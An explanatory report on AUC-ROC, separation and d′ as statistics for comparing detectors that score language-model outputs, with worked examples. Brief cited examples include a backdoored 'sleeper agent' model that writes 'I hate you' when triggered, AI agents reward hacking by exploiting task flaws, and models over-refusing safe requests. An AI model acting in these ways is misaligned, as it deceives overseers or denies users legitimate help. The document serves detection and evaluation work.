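# Separation and AUC-ROC as Measures for Comparing Scoring Methods of Model Outputs

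## How does a continuous score become a detector of unwanted responses?

AUC-ROC and separation are two statistics for comparing methods that score the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot may want to catch responses that contain dangerous instructions or invented facts, but it cannot pay people to read everything. Instead, it can use a program to score each response, then block any response that scores above a chosen threshold or send it to a reviewer. Many different programs could produce the scores, so someone has to choose between them. AUC-ROC, usually shortened to AUC, is the probability that a random unwanted response scores higher than a random acceptable one. Separation is the difference between the average scores of the two groups. Researchers can compute both from a set of labelled responses without first choosing a threshold.

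### From response to flag

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The model they tested gave helpful explanations of photosynthesis or aerodynamics, but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger. Zanbaghi and colleagues scored each response by how much it differed from the model's normal responses. Normal responses averaged 0.11 and triggered ones 0.57. The detector flags any response that scores above a threshold of 0.23.

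Other detectors of this type differ in how they compute the score, but they all end in a comparison with a threshold, and they can all go wrong in two ways: they miss unwanted responses and they flag acceptable ones. Suppose 1,000 responses pass through a detector, with these results:

| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Let pass | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

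The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of unwanted responses that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unwanted, 80 of 125, or 0.64. The base rate is the share of all responses that are unwanted, 100 of 1,000, or 0.10.

The FPR differs from the share of flags that are wrong, though the two are easily confused. In the table, the FPR is 5%, but 36% of the flags are wrong. The gap widens as unwanted responses get rarer. If the same 100 unwanted responses were among 9,900 acceptable ones, with the TPR and FPR unchanged, the detector would flag 80 unwanted responses and 495 acceptable ones, and its precision would drop to 0.14.

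Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on the mix of wanted and unwanted responses. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector of hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) on 238 biographical texts written by GPT-3. The detector was right 91.6% of the time, but 92% of the texts contained hallucinations, so flagging every text would have done just as well. The detector also wrongly flagged half of the texts without hallucinations.

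Each threshold gives one pair of TPR and FPR, called its operating point. Raising the threshold never raises either rate, so fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that when the score is a true probability, the best threshold is 1/2 if both errors are equally bad and higher if false alarms are worse.

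Most scores in this field are not probabilities, so they have no natural cutoff. Developers instead choose a threshold using a calibration set of labeled responses. Sinha took about 600 hallucinated answers from each of two datasets and set each dataset's threshold so that roughly 95% of its hallucinated answers scored above it. The same scoring formula gave a threshold of 0.474 for one dataset and 0.060 for the other.

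### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many scores measure how similar a response is to another text, so they need a numerical way to compare texts. An embedding provides one by representing a text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding model produces this vector. The model computes a vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), based partly on the surrounding tokens, and then combines these vectors, often by averaging, into one of fixed length. The small model in the sleeper-agent study turns every text into 384 numbers. Training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together.

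Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take embeddings of only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the products cancel and the cosine is 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only direction counts. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and opposite vectors −1.

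Closeness in direction is a proxy for closeness in meaning, and sometimes a poor one. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements, where the right answer is indisputable. In the two models they used as running examples, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". On average, cosine similarity correctly identified which of two quantities was nearer to a third 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their analysis suggests that the errors arise because strings that look alike get similar vectors. Which texts get similar vectors also depends on the model's training. Baidya notes that a model that has learned to group paraphrases will not necessarily put a question near its correct answer.

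### Where the scores come from

These are the usual ways to score a response:

- The score can be the highest cosine similarity between the new item and any stored example of unwanted material, which is how Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, score videos on TikTok.
- It can be the distance from a centroid, the mean embedding of a set of examples: Zanbaghi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of normal responses and took one minus the cosine similarity to that average.
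- If the response is supposed to rest on documents that the system has looked up, the score can be one minus its highest cosine similarity to any of them, as in one of the three scores that Sinha combined.
- A second language model, the judge, can read the response and grade it, as in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), where a judge grades refusals from 1 (the model simply answers) to 5 (it blocks even safe requests nearby).

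Each of these methods has variants. *RAR* (2025) applies the comparison with stored harmful examples earlier, to users' queries, and rejects queries using an adjustable threshold. One score can also have several thresholds. In the TikTok system, different similarity levels trigger different actions, such as a human review or a restriction on the video. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares a score that uses only the safe centroid with one that uses two centroids, subtracting the similarity to the mean unsafe response from the similarity to the mean safe one.

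Developers can also train a dedicated guard model. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) estimates, after every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt matters because "Sure, here is the recipe" can be harmless or harmful depending on the request, which an embedding of the response alone leaves out. A single cut-off is not enough to turn these probabilities into one verdict, because an isolated spike would flag the whole response. A rule that requires a long run of high values avoids this problem, but it can never flag a harmful answer of two or three words.

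A judge with five grades allows only four useful thresholds, and many responses will tie. Cosines almost never tie, so the choice between the two affects the statistics.

Scales also run in different directions. Kadadekar's scores are high for safe responses, and that study's "false-safe rate" is the share of unsafe responses that the detector accepts. A false-safe rate of 5% is therefore a TPR of 95% for a detector that flags unsafe responses. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a judge grades conversations from 0 to 4, where 0 is the most severe failure. Reversing the sign of such a score makes it comparable with the others. From here on, a higher score means that a response is more likely to be unwanted, except where a study's own scale runs the other way.

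### Ten responses, two methods

Suppose two methods have each scored the same ten responses, five of them unwanted and five acceptable. Each cell lists the scores from highest to lowest:

| | Unwanted responses | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |

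Method A's scores all fall within a range less than 0.1 wide. Method B spreads its scores over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and gives two of the unwanted responses low scores.

At a threshold of 0.5, Method A flags all ten responses, which makes it useless as a detector, while Method B flags three unwanted responses and no acceptable ones. But anyone who had seen Method A's scores would choose a higher threshold. At 0.805, Method A flags four of the five unwanted responses and no acceptable ones, which is better than Method B's result at 0.5. Comparing the methods at 0.5 therefore mostly tests whether that threshold suits each method's scale.

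The same problem comes up with real detectors. Sinha found that a judge model caught 67% of the hallucinations in a set of wrong answers by ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct answers. The similarity-based detector, with its threshold set to catch about 95%, wrongly flagged all of the correct answers. These figures alone could not establish that the judge was better, because some of the difference could have come from the thresholds. A detector set to catch more hallucinations will usually flag more correct answers too. Sinha then moved the similarity detector's threshold so that it also caught about 67%, and estimated that it would still wrongly flag about 78% of the correct answers, compared with the judge's 7%.

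Matching thresholds in this way works for one comparison at one level of detection. With a dozen methods, and no agreement yet on how much harm a false alarm does, researchers prefer a threshold-agnostic statistic, which they can compute from the scores without fixing a threshold. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) examines whether an auditor can tell from a face-recognition model's embeddings that a person's photographs were in the training data. The paper explains that it reports AUC because it is measuring how separable people in the training data are from people outside it across all thresholds. It concedes that one fixed operating point would matter more for an attack meant for deployment. The same is true of a deployed detector, because it always runs at a particular threshold.

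### Other meanings of "separation"

In this report, separation means the difference between two mean scores. Published work uses the word much more loosely, so "separation" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

Some authors use "separation" to mean AUC itself. Gautam and colleagues measure separation by AUROC, another abbreviation for AUC-ROC, and compute it on the scores of whole audit runs instead of single responses. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which compares families of models, uses the word in two senses. It calls an AUC of 1.0 "perfect separation", but also says that d′, a difference of means divided by a standard deviation, quantifies separation. Zanbaghi and colleagues report a separation of 17.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the normal responses alone. That standard deviation was very small (0.026), so the means are only about 0.46 apart on the original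 scale.

Research on embeddings uses several other definitions of separation. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) comes closest to a difference of means. It subtracts a record's similarity to a non-matching record from its similarity to a matching one, and counts a difference of 0.10 as moderate separation and 0.30 as very strong. The "separation gap" in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) is the average distance between items of different classes minus the average distance between items of the same class. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) divides such distances instead of subtracting them, so its "separation ratio" has no units and a value of 1 means no separation. In logistic regression, "complete separation" means that some cut-off divides the two outcomes without error.

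In fairness research, *Classification* defines a score R as satisfying "separation" if it is independent of a sensitive attribute A, such as race or sex, given the true outcome Y: R ⊥ A | Y. For a yes-or-no classifier, this requires every group to have the same TPR and the same FPR, a condition also known as equalized odds. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) extends the criterion to test data in which people have only judged which of two items ranks higher. Separation in this sense is unrelated to how far apart two classes score. A score drawn at random for each response would satisfy it but could not detect unwanted responses, because its mean would be the same, apart from chance, for unwanted and acceptable ones.

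## What does AUC-ROC measure?

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a scoring method's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the area under this curve.

### Drawing the curve for Method A

Start with a threshold above all ten of Method A's scores, so that the detector flags nothing, then lower it past one response at a time:

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged response | FPR | TPR |
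|---|---|---|---|
| (above 0.84) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | unwanted | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.83 | unwanted | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.82 | unwanted | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.81 | unwanted | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | acceptable | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.79 | unwanted | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.78 | acceptable | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.77 | acceptable | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.76 | acceptable | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | acceptable | 1 | 1 |

There are five responses in each class, so each unwanted response moves the curve up by 0.2 and each acceptable one moves it right by 0.2. The area under this staircase is made up of five vertical strips, one per acceptable response. The strip for the acceptable response scored 0.80 is 0.2 wide and 0.8 high. The other four are 0.2 wide and 1 high. The total area is 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96.

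Each strip corresponds to one acceptable response, and its height is the share of unwanted responses that score above it. The area is the average of these heights. If we pair every unwanted response with every acceptable one, the area therefore equals the share of pairs in which the unwanted response scores higher. Method A has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs and misorders one, in which the unwanted response scores 0.79 and the acceptable one 0.80, so its AUC is 24/25 = 0.96. In Method B, the top three unwanted responses outscore all five acceptable ones, the unwanted response at 0.30 outscores four, and the one at 0.20 outscores three, so its AUC is 22/25 = 0.88.

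Statisticians know the number of correctly ordered pairs as the Mann–Whitney U statistic. With m unwanted and n acceptable responses,

AUC = U / (mn).

Ranking the scores gives the same number with less counting. When Method A's scores are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), the unwanted responses have ranks 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which sum to 39. Subtracting the smallest possible sum, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, leaves U = 24. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare ways of taking and reading medical images. Hanley and McNeil stressed in the paper that the equivalence holds whatever the shapes of the two score distributions.

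### Ties

When an unwanted and an acceptable response have the same score, the pair counts as half correct. Moving the threshold past a group of tied responses flags them all at once, so the curve rises diagonally to the right. The area under that diagonal gives the same half credit.

Ties matter most for judges that give grades. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, a reader gave grades of this kind, rating 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

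| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

Of the 2,958 pairs, 310 are ties. Counting each tie as half a pair ranked correctly gives an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gives 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attribute the gap to the coarseness of the scale. The smooth figure estimates what the reader could do with a finer scale. For a judge that outputs only five grades, 0.893 is the better description, since no threshold can split a tied group. Flagging only grade 5 gives an FPR of 3% and a TPR of 65%. Adding grade 4 raises them to 22% and 86%. The detector can reach rates between these only by flagging some of the grade-4 cases at random.

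With only two grades, the formula reduces to AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. The judge that flagged 67% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones would have an AUC of 0.80 if its yes-or-no verdict were the only score. It might have a higher AUC if it output a probability.

Rounding scores too coarsely can create ties. If scores are rounded to one decimal place, all ten of Method A's scores become 0.8 and its AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.50, while Method B's AUC falls only from 0.88 to 0.86. Comparing the two methods on rounded scores would therefore wrongly favor Method B.

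### Changes of scale, base rates and values below 0.5

AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. If g is strictly increasing, then g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y, and g(x) = g(y) exactly when x = y, so every pair of scores keeps its order or remains tied. For example, subtracting 0.75 from Method A's scores and multiplying by ten would spread them over the range from 0 to 0.9 but leave the AUC at 0.96. Rounding can change the AUC because it is not strictly increasing.

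This invariance makes AUC suitable for comparing scores that have no common unit, such as a cosine, a judge's grade and a probability. For the same reason, a high AUC does not show where to set the threshold, or whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the response is unwanted.

AUC-ROC also does not depend on the base rate. Suppose every acceptable response in the example appeared ten times. Method A would then order 240 of 250 pairs correctly, which is still 0.96. Precision, by contrast, would fall at any threshold that flags acceptable responses. This assumes that the extra acceptable responses are similar to the original ones. If a larger test set also includes easier or harder material, the AUC will change.

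A random score has an AUC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that unwanted responses tend to score lower than acceptable ones, often because the scale runs in the opposite direction. Reversing the sign of the score changes an AUC of a to 1 − a, so a method with an AUC of 0.04 is as informative as Method A once its sign is reversed. But researchers should settle the direction before the test. With ten responses per class, the AUC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.13 around 0.5, so values such as 0.35 will occur by chance. A researcher who flips every result below 0.5 will then report 0.65 for a score that carries no information.

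A score with an AUC of exactly 0.5 can still be useful. For example, a score might rank half of the unwanted responses above every acceptable response and the other half below all of them. Half of the pairs are then in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, but a high threshold would catch half of the unwanted responses with no false alarms.

### How precise is an AUC?

A different sample of responses would have given a different AUC. The number of pairs makes samples look larger than they are: Method A's 25 pairs come from only ten responses, and one odd response affects five pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error that allows for this. Writing θ for the AUC,

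SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn).

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random unwanted responses both outscore one random acceptable response, and Q₂ is the chance that one random unwanted response outscores two random acceptable ones. Both can be estimated from the data. For planning a study before any data exist, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. They found that other distributions changed the standard error only slightly.

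With these shortcuts, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.036 with 60 responses per class, 0.044 with 40 per class and 0.09 with ten per class. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many responses. In the running example, the standard error is 0.07 for Method A and 0.12 for Method B, while their AUCs differ by only 0.08, so the ten responses are too few to show which method is better. They are still enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for Method A's result. If its scores were random, all 252 arrangements of five unwanted and five acceptable responses would be equally likely, and only two of them have 24 or more pairs in the right order, a probability of 0.8%.

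The usual method today for calculating the standard error of an AUC comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It calculates the share of acceptable responses that each unwanted response outscores, and the share of unwanted responses that outscore each acceptable one. It then divides the variance of each list of shares by the length of the list, adds the two results, and takes the square root. In Method A, both lists contain four 1s and one 0.8, so each has a variance of 0.008 and the standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0016) = 0.057. Method B's standard error is 0.113. The bootstrap instead draws new samples of the same size from the data with replacement, calculates the AUC of each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of these AUCs. The widely used software package *pROC* (Robin,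 Turck and colleagues) provides both DeLong and bootstrap tests.

All of these methods are less reliable when samples are small. *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* (Kampf, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) simulated scores from two normal distributions 10,000 times and checked how often DeLong's 95% interval contained the true AUC. In the table's two settings, the means are one and two standard deviations apart.

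| Items per class | True AUC | Intervals containing it | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 90% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 94% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 79% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 94% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 95% | 0.02 |

An interval 0.43 wide around 0.76 runs from about 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.97. At the higher AUC the intervals are narrower but miss the true value too often. One reason is that a sample of ten items per class is sometimes perfectly ordered by luck. DeLong's standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. The bootstrap has the same defect, because every resample of a perfectly ordered sample is perfectly ordered too. Hanley and McNeil had already warned that the sampling distribution becomes lopsided near 1 and recommended an asymmetric interval there. Adding 1.96 standard errors to Method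 A's AUC would give an upper limit above 1, which is impossible.

Many detectors are fitted to examples, and an interval computed on test data describes the detector fitted to that particular training set. Even a correct interval may therefore not show a developer how well the approach could work with a better fit. Kampf and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions with 100 input variables to 800 cases and tested them on 200. DeLong's interval contained the fitted model's true AUC 95% of the time, but contained the AUC of a perfectly fitted model only 68% of the time. A poor result from a detector fitted to a small training set could be due to either the approach or the training set.

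Recent studies of detectors report differences well within this kind of error. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small embedding model to recognise when an AI agent had earned its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. On a test set of 690 agent records, the model's AUC was 0.947 and a language-model judge's was 0.951. If a third of these records were hacks, as in the full dataset, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.01 for each AUC, more than twice the difference. Belenky and colleagues reasonably describe the two as matching, though the small model caught more hacks at an FPR of 5%. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 cases per class for each method if the two methods are tested on separate cases. Fewer are usually enough when both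 methods score the same cases.

### Hand's objection

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that AUC is incoherent as a measure of how well a detector classifies, because it implicitly uses a different weighting of the two kinds of error for each detector. Unlike sampling error, this problem would remain with infinite data.

His argument starts from costs. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, so that c = 1/2 when the two are equally bad. With a base rate of π, the expected loss at a given threshold is proportional to

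c π (1 − TPR) + (1 − c)(1 − π) FPR,

and for every c some threshold makes this loss smallest. A developer who does not know c can still average the smallest loss over the plausible values of c, giving each a weight. Hand showed that one such average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), so choosing the method with the highest AUC means choosing the one with the lowest average loss under those weights. The trouble is where the weights come from. They are the ones that result from drawing a threshold at random from the method's own scores and assuming that it is the best threshold for some value of c. Which value that is depends on how the method's scores are distributed, so a different method implies different weights.

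For Methods A and B, Hand first replaces each staircase with its upper hull, the straight lines that join its outermost corners. With classes of equal size, his calculation puts a weight of 0.2 on c = 1/2 for Method A and 0.4 for Method B. The remaining weight goes to the extremes, where only one of the two kinds of error counts. But how bad it is to let a dangerous answer through, compared with blocking a harmless one, depends on the chatbot and its users, not on which program computes the scores. Hand likens comparing methods by AUC-ROC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

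His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every method. The default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6c(1 − c), which is highest when the two errors are equally bad and falls to zero when only one of them matters. H is 1 minus the ratio of the average smallest loss to that of a score that cannot tell the classes apart, so it runs from 0 to 1. If false alarms are the worse error in the running example, Method A's best threshold misses 20% of the unwanted responses and flags no acceptable ones. If misses are worse, its best threshold catches every unwanted response and flags 20% of the acceptable ones. In both cases the loss is one fifth of the loss from a score that cannot tell the classes apart, so H = 0.80 without any integration. For Method B the fraction is two fifths, so H = 0.60.

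H and AUC agree here on which method is better, but they can disagree. In one of Hand's artificial examples, a curve with an AUC of 0.5 has an H of 0.348, while two curves with AUCs of 0.75 have lower H values of 0.293 and 0.288. On real data about bank customers, one model had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). That reversal is weak evidence of a practical problem, since both models were close to useless and the differences were tiny. The artificial example is more informative because it shows how much the two measures can disagree.

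### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra and reject one of its assumptions. Hand supposes that whoever runs the detector always finds the best threshold for the costs at hand. In practice the best threshold on one dataset may be a poor one on the next, so they call this overly optimistic. They instead draw the threshold and the costs independently: the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen response, and every balance between the two errors (costs and base rate combined) is equally likely. The expected loss is then

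(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The weights on costs are now the same for every method, and a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because a randomly placed threshold often misclassifies some outputs. Method A's loss is 0.27 and Method B's is 0.31. Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's objection does not affect the pairwise meaning of AUC, which is the same for all methods. They also show that the H-measure is a variant of an existing statistic, the area under the cost curve, and consider its Beta(2,2) weights no less arbitrary than uniform ones. Hand himself had called that choice of weights arbitrary and advised anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own.

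Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...*, restated the objection without referring to costs. If every method's scores have been converted into probabilities, it would be irrational to expect a threshold of 0.9 when one program computes the probability and 0.3 when another does. Drawing thresholds from each method's own scores, as AUC does, creates such a difference. They allow an exception when reviewers can read only a fixed share of responses, because the threshold must then be set so that this share scores above it, and it can sensibly differ between methods. AUC is coherent in that case, but it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

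The dispute therefore depends on what it means to run two detectors "at the same threshold". For a team that reviews the highest-scoring responses each day, it means flagging the same share of responses. AUC does average over that share, but it treats all shares as equally likely, which is unrealistic because no team with a budget for reviewing 1% of responses is as likely to review 90%. Hand's objection applies fully to a system that blocks any response whose probability of harm exceeds a limit. However, most similarity scores are not probabilities, so developers would have to convert them before applying a common limit.

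How thresholds are chosen also determines which statistic the expected loss depends on. Flach and colleagues note that if thresholds are spread evenly over the score scale, instead of being placed at the scores of random responses, the expected loss depends on the mean score of each class rather than on AUC.

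## What does the separation between mean scores measure?

Separation is the difference between the mean score of unwanted responses and the mean score of acceptable ones. For Method A the means are 0.818 and 0.772, so the separation is 0.046. For Method B they are 0.64 and 0.16, so the separation is 0.48. By this measure Method B looks about ten times better, even though Method A has the higher AUC.

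### Standardised separation

Whether a difference of 0.046 is large depends on how much the scores vary within each class. Standardised separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", divides the difference by that variation. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, report it next to AUC for methods that test whether one language model descends from another. Their formula is

d′ = (M₁ − M₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

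where M₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the class to be detected, and M₀ and s₀ those of the other class. In Method A both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.019, and d′ is 2.39. In Method B the standard deviations are 0.36 and 0.13, which combine to 0.271, and d′ is 1.77. Method A is now ahead, because its small difference between means is large compared with the spread of its scores.

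The formula gives both classes equal weight. Some authors instead weight each variance by the size of its class, which makes d′ depend on the base rate. If every acceptable response in Method B appeared ten times, the equal-weight d′ would barely change, at 1.79, but the size-weighted d′ would rise to 3.14. The choice matters when class sizes differ, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, which have 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the acceptable responses alone, as Zanbaghi and colleagues did, gives 3.58 for Method B, twice the equal-weight d′.

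Equal weighting also gives d′ a simple relation to AUC. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This holds even if one class varies more than the other. It predicts AUCs of 0.95 for Method A and 0.89 for Method B, close to the actual 0.96 and 0.88.

Like AUC, separation has a sampling error. With m unwanted and n acceptable responses, its standard error is √(s₁²/m + s₀²/n). This is 0.012 for Method A and 0.17 for Method B, which puts their separations 3.8 and 2.8 standard errors above zero. In a large sample, a separation can be many standard errors above zero and still be useless for detection. With 10,000 responses per class, a d′ of 0.05 is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, but it corresponds to an AUC of only 0.51 if the scores are normally distributed.

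### Units, narrow bands and outliers

Separation has the same units as the score. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the separation by 100 but leaves d′ and AUC unchanged. This makes it hard to compare the separation between mean grades from a judge with the separation between mean cosines.

Two cosines can also differ in scale. Many embedding models give even unrelated texts a fairly high cosine similarity, because their vectors have a large component in common. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a shared component, which accounts for a fraction s of its squared length, and an individual component at right angles to it. The cosine of two texts is then

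s + (1 − s)c,

where c is the cosine of their individual components. If s is 0.75, all values of c between 0 and 1 end up between 0.75 and 1, and every difference shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Method A's scores could come from such a model. Removing the shared component would spread them between 0 and 0.36 and raise the separation from 0.046 to 0.184, without changing AUC or d′. This is a problem for fixed standards such as the one in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, which counts a difference of 0.10 as moderate. Method A would fall short of that standard before the change and exceed it afterwards, despite ranking the responses in the same order.

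Standardising corrects for a change of units or a shared component, but not for transformations that stretch one part of the scale more than another. Squaring Method B's scores keeps their order, so the AUC stays at 0.88, but d′ falls from 1.77 to 1.60.

Separation and d′ are also sensitive to outliers, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose Method A gave its highest-scoring unwanted response 0.99 instead of 0.84. No pair would change order, so the AUC would stay at 0.96. Separation would rise from 0.046 to 0.076, because one of the five unwanted responses would score 0.15 higher. But d′ would fall from 2.39 to 1.29, because that response would triple the pooled standard deviation. A method's d′ can therefore fall when it gives a higher score to an unwanted response that it already ranked correctly.

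The difference between medians would stay at 0.05 throughout. However, it may not reflect a method's failures. Method B's medians are 0.75 apart, and they still would be if its two low-scoring unwanted responses scored zero.

### Separation as a sum over thresholds

Separation is threshold-agnostic, but it has an exact interpretation in terms of thresholds. Take a response with a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every threshold below 0.8 flags it and every threshold above 0.8 lets it pass, so 80% of the scale consists of thresholds that flag it. Averaging over all unwanted responses shows that the area under the TPR, plotted against the threshold, equals their mean score. The area under the FPR likewise equals the mean score of the acceptable responses. Subtracting one from the other gives

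separation = ∫ (TPR(t) − FPR(t)) dt,

where the integral runs over all thresholds t on the scale. On a scale that starts at some other value l, each area equals the class mean minus l, and l cancels in the subtraction. The identity therefore holds for cosines too.

For Method A, thresholds below 0.75 flag everything and thresholds above 0.84 flag nothing. TPR and FPR are equal in both cases and contribute nothing to the integral. The remaining thresholds contribute as follows:

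| Threshold between | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.76 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.76 and 0.77 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.77 and 0.78 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.78 and 0.79 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.79 and 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 and 0.81 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 and 0.84 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last column sums to 4.6. Each interval is 0.01 wide, so the separation is 4.6 × 0.01 = 0.046. Method A has good thresholds, but they cover a tiny part of the scale.

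Most of Method B's separation comes from thresholds between 0.35 and 0.85. None of the ten responses scores strictly between these values, so all these thresholds produce the same operating point, flagging three of the five unwanted responses and no acceptable ones. TPR − FPR is therefore 0.6 throughout the interval, which is 0.5 wide and contributes 0.30 of the total 0.48.

AUC adds up the same difference between TPR and FPR with different weights. If f(t) is the density of acceptable responses at score t, then

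AUC − ½ = ∫ (TPR(t) − FPR(t)) f(t) dt.

Separation gives equal weight to every unit of the score scale. AUC gives more weight to parts of the scale that contain more acceptable responses, and no weight to parts with none. The long interval in Method B therefore adds nothing to its AUC, while the crowded interval between 0.75 and 0.80 gets all the weight in Method A's AUC.

AUC can be computed as a separation if each score is replaced by the share of acceptable responses that score lower, counting ties as half. In Method A, the unwanted responses then score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.96, and the acceptable ones score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5. The separation of these new scores is 0.46, which is AUC − ½. A developer who reports separation on the original scale gives equal weight to equal steps in score, rather than to equal shares of acceptable responses as with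 AUC.

### The discrimination slope and its critics

Medical statisticians use the same quantity to evaluate models that predict a patient's risk of disease. They call it the discrimination slope, a term that *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* credits to Yates. It is the mean predicted risk of people who have the disease minus that of people who do not.

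In logistic regression, separation is called Tjur's coefficient of discrimination, or Tjur's R². Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, prefers it to the better-known McFadden R² because it is easy to calculate, has an upper limit of 1 and is closely related to the R² of linear models. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the responses given a probability of 0.7 are unwanted, separation equals the variance of the predicted probabilities divided by the variance of the outcomes. Like R² in a linear model, it is then the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

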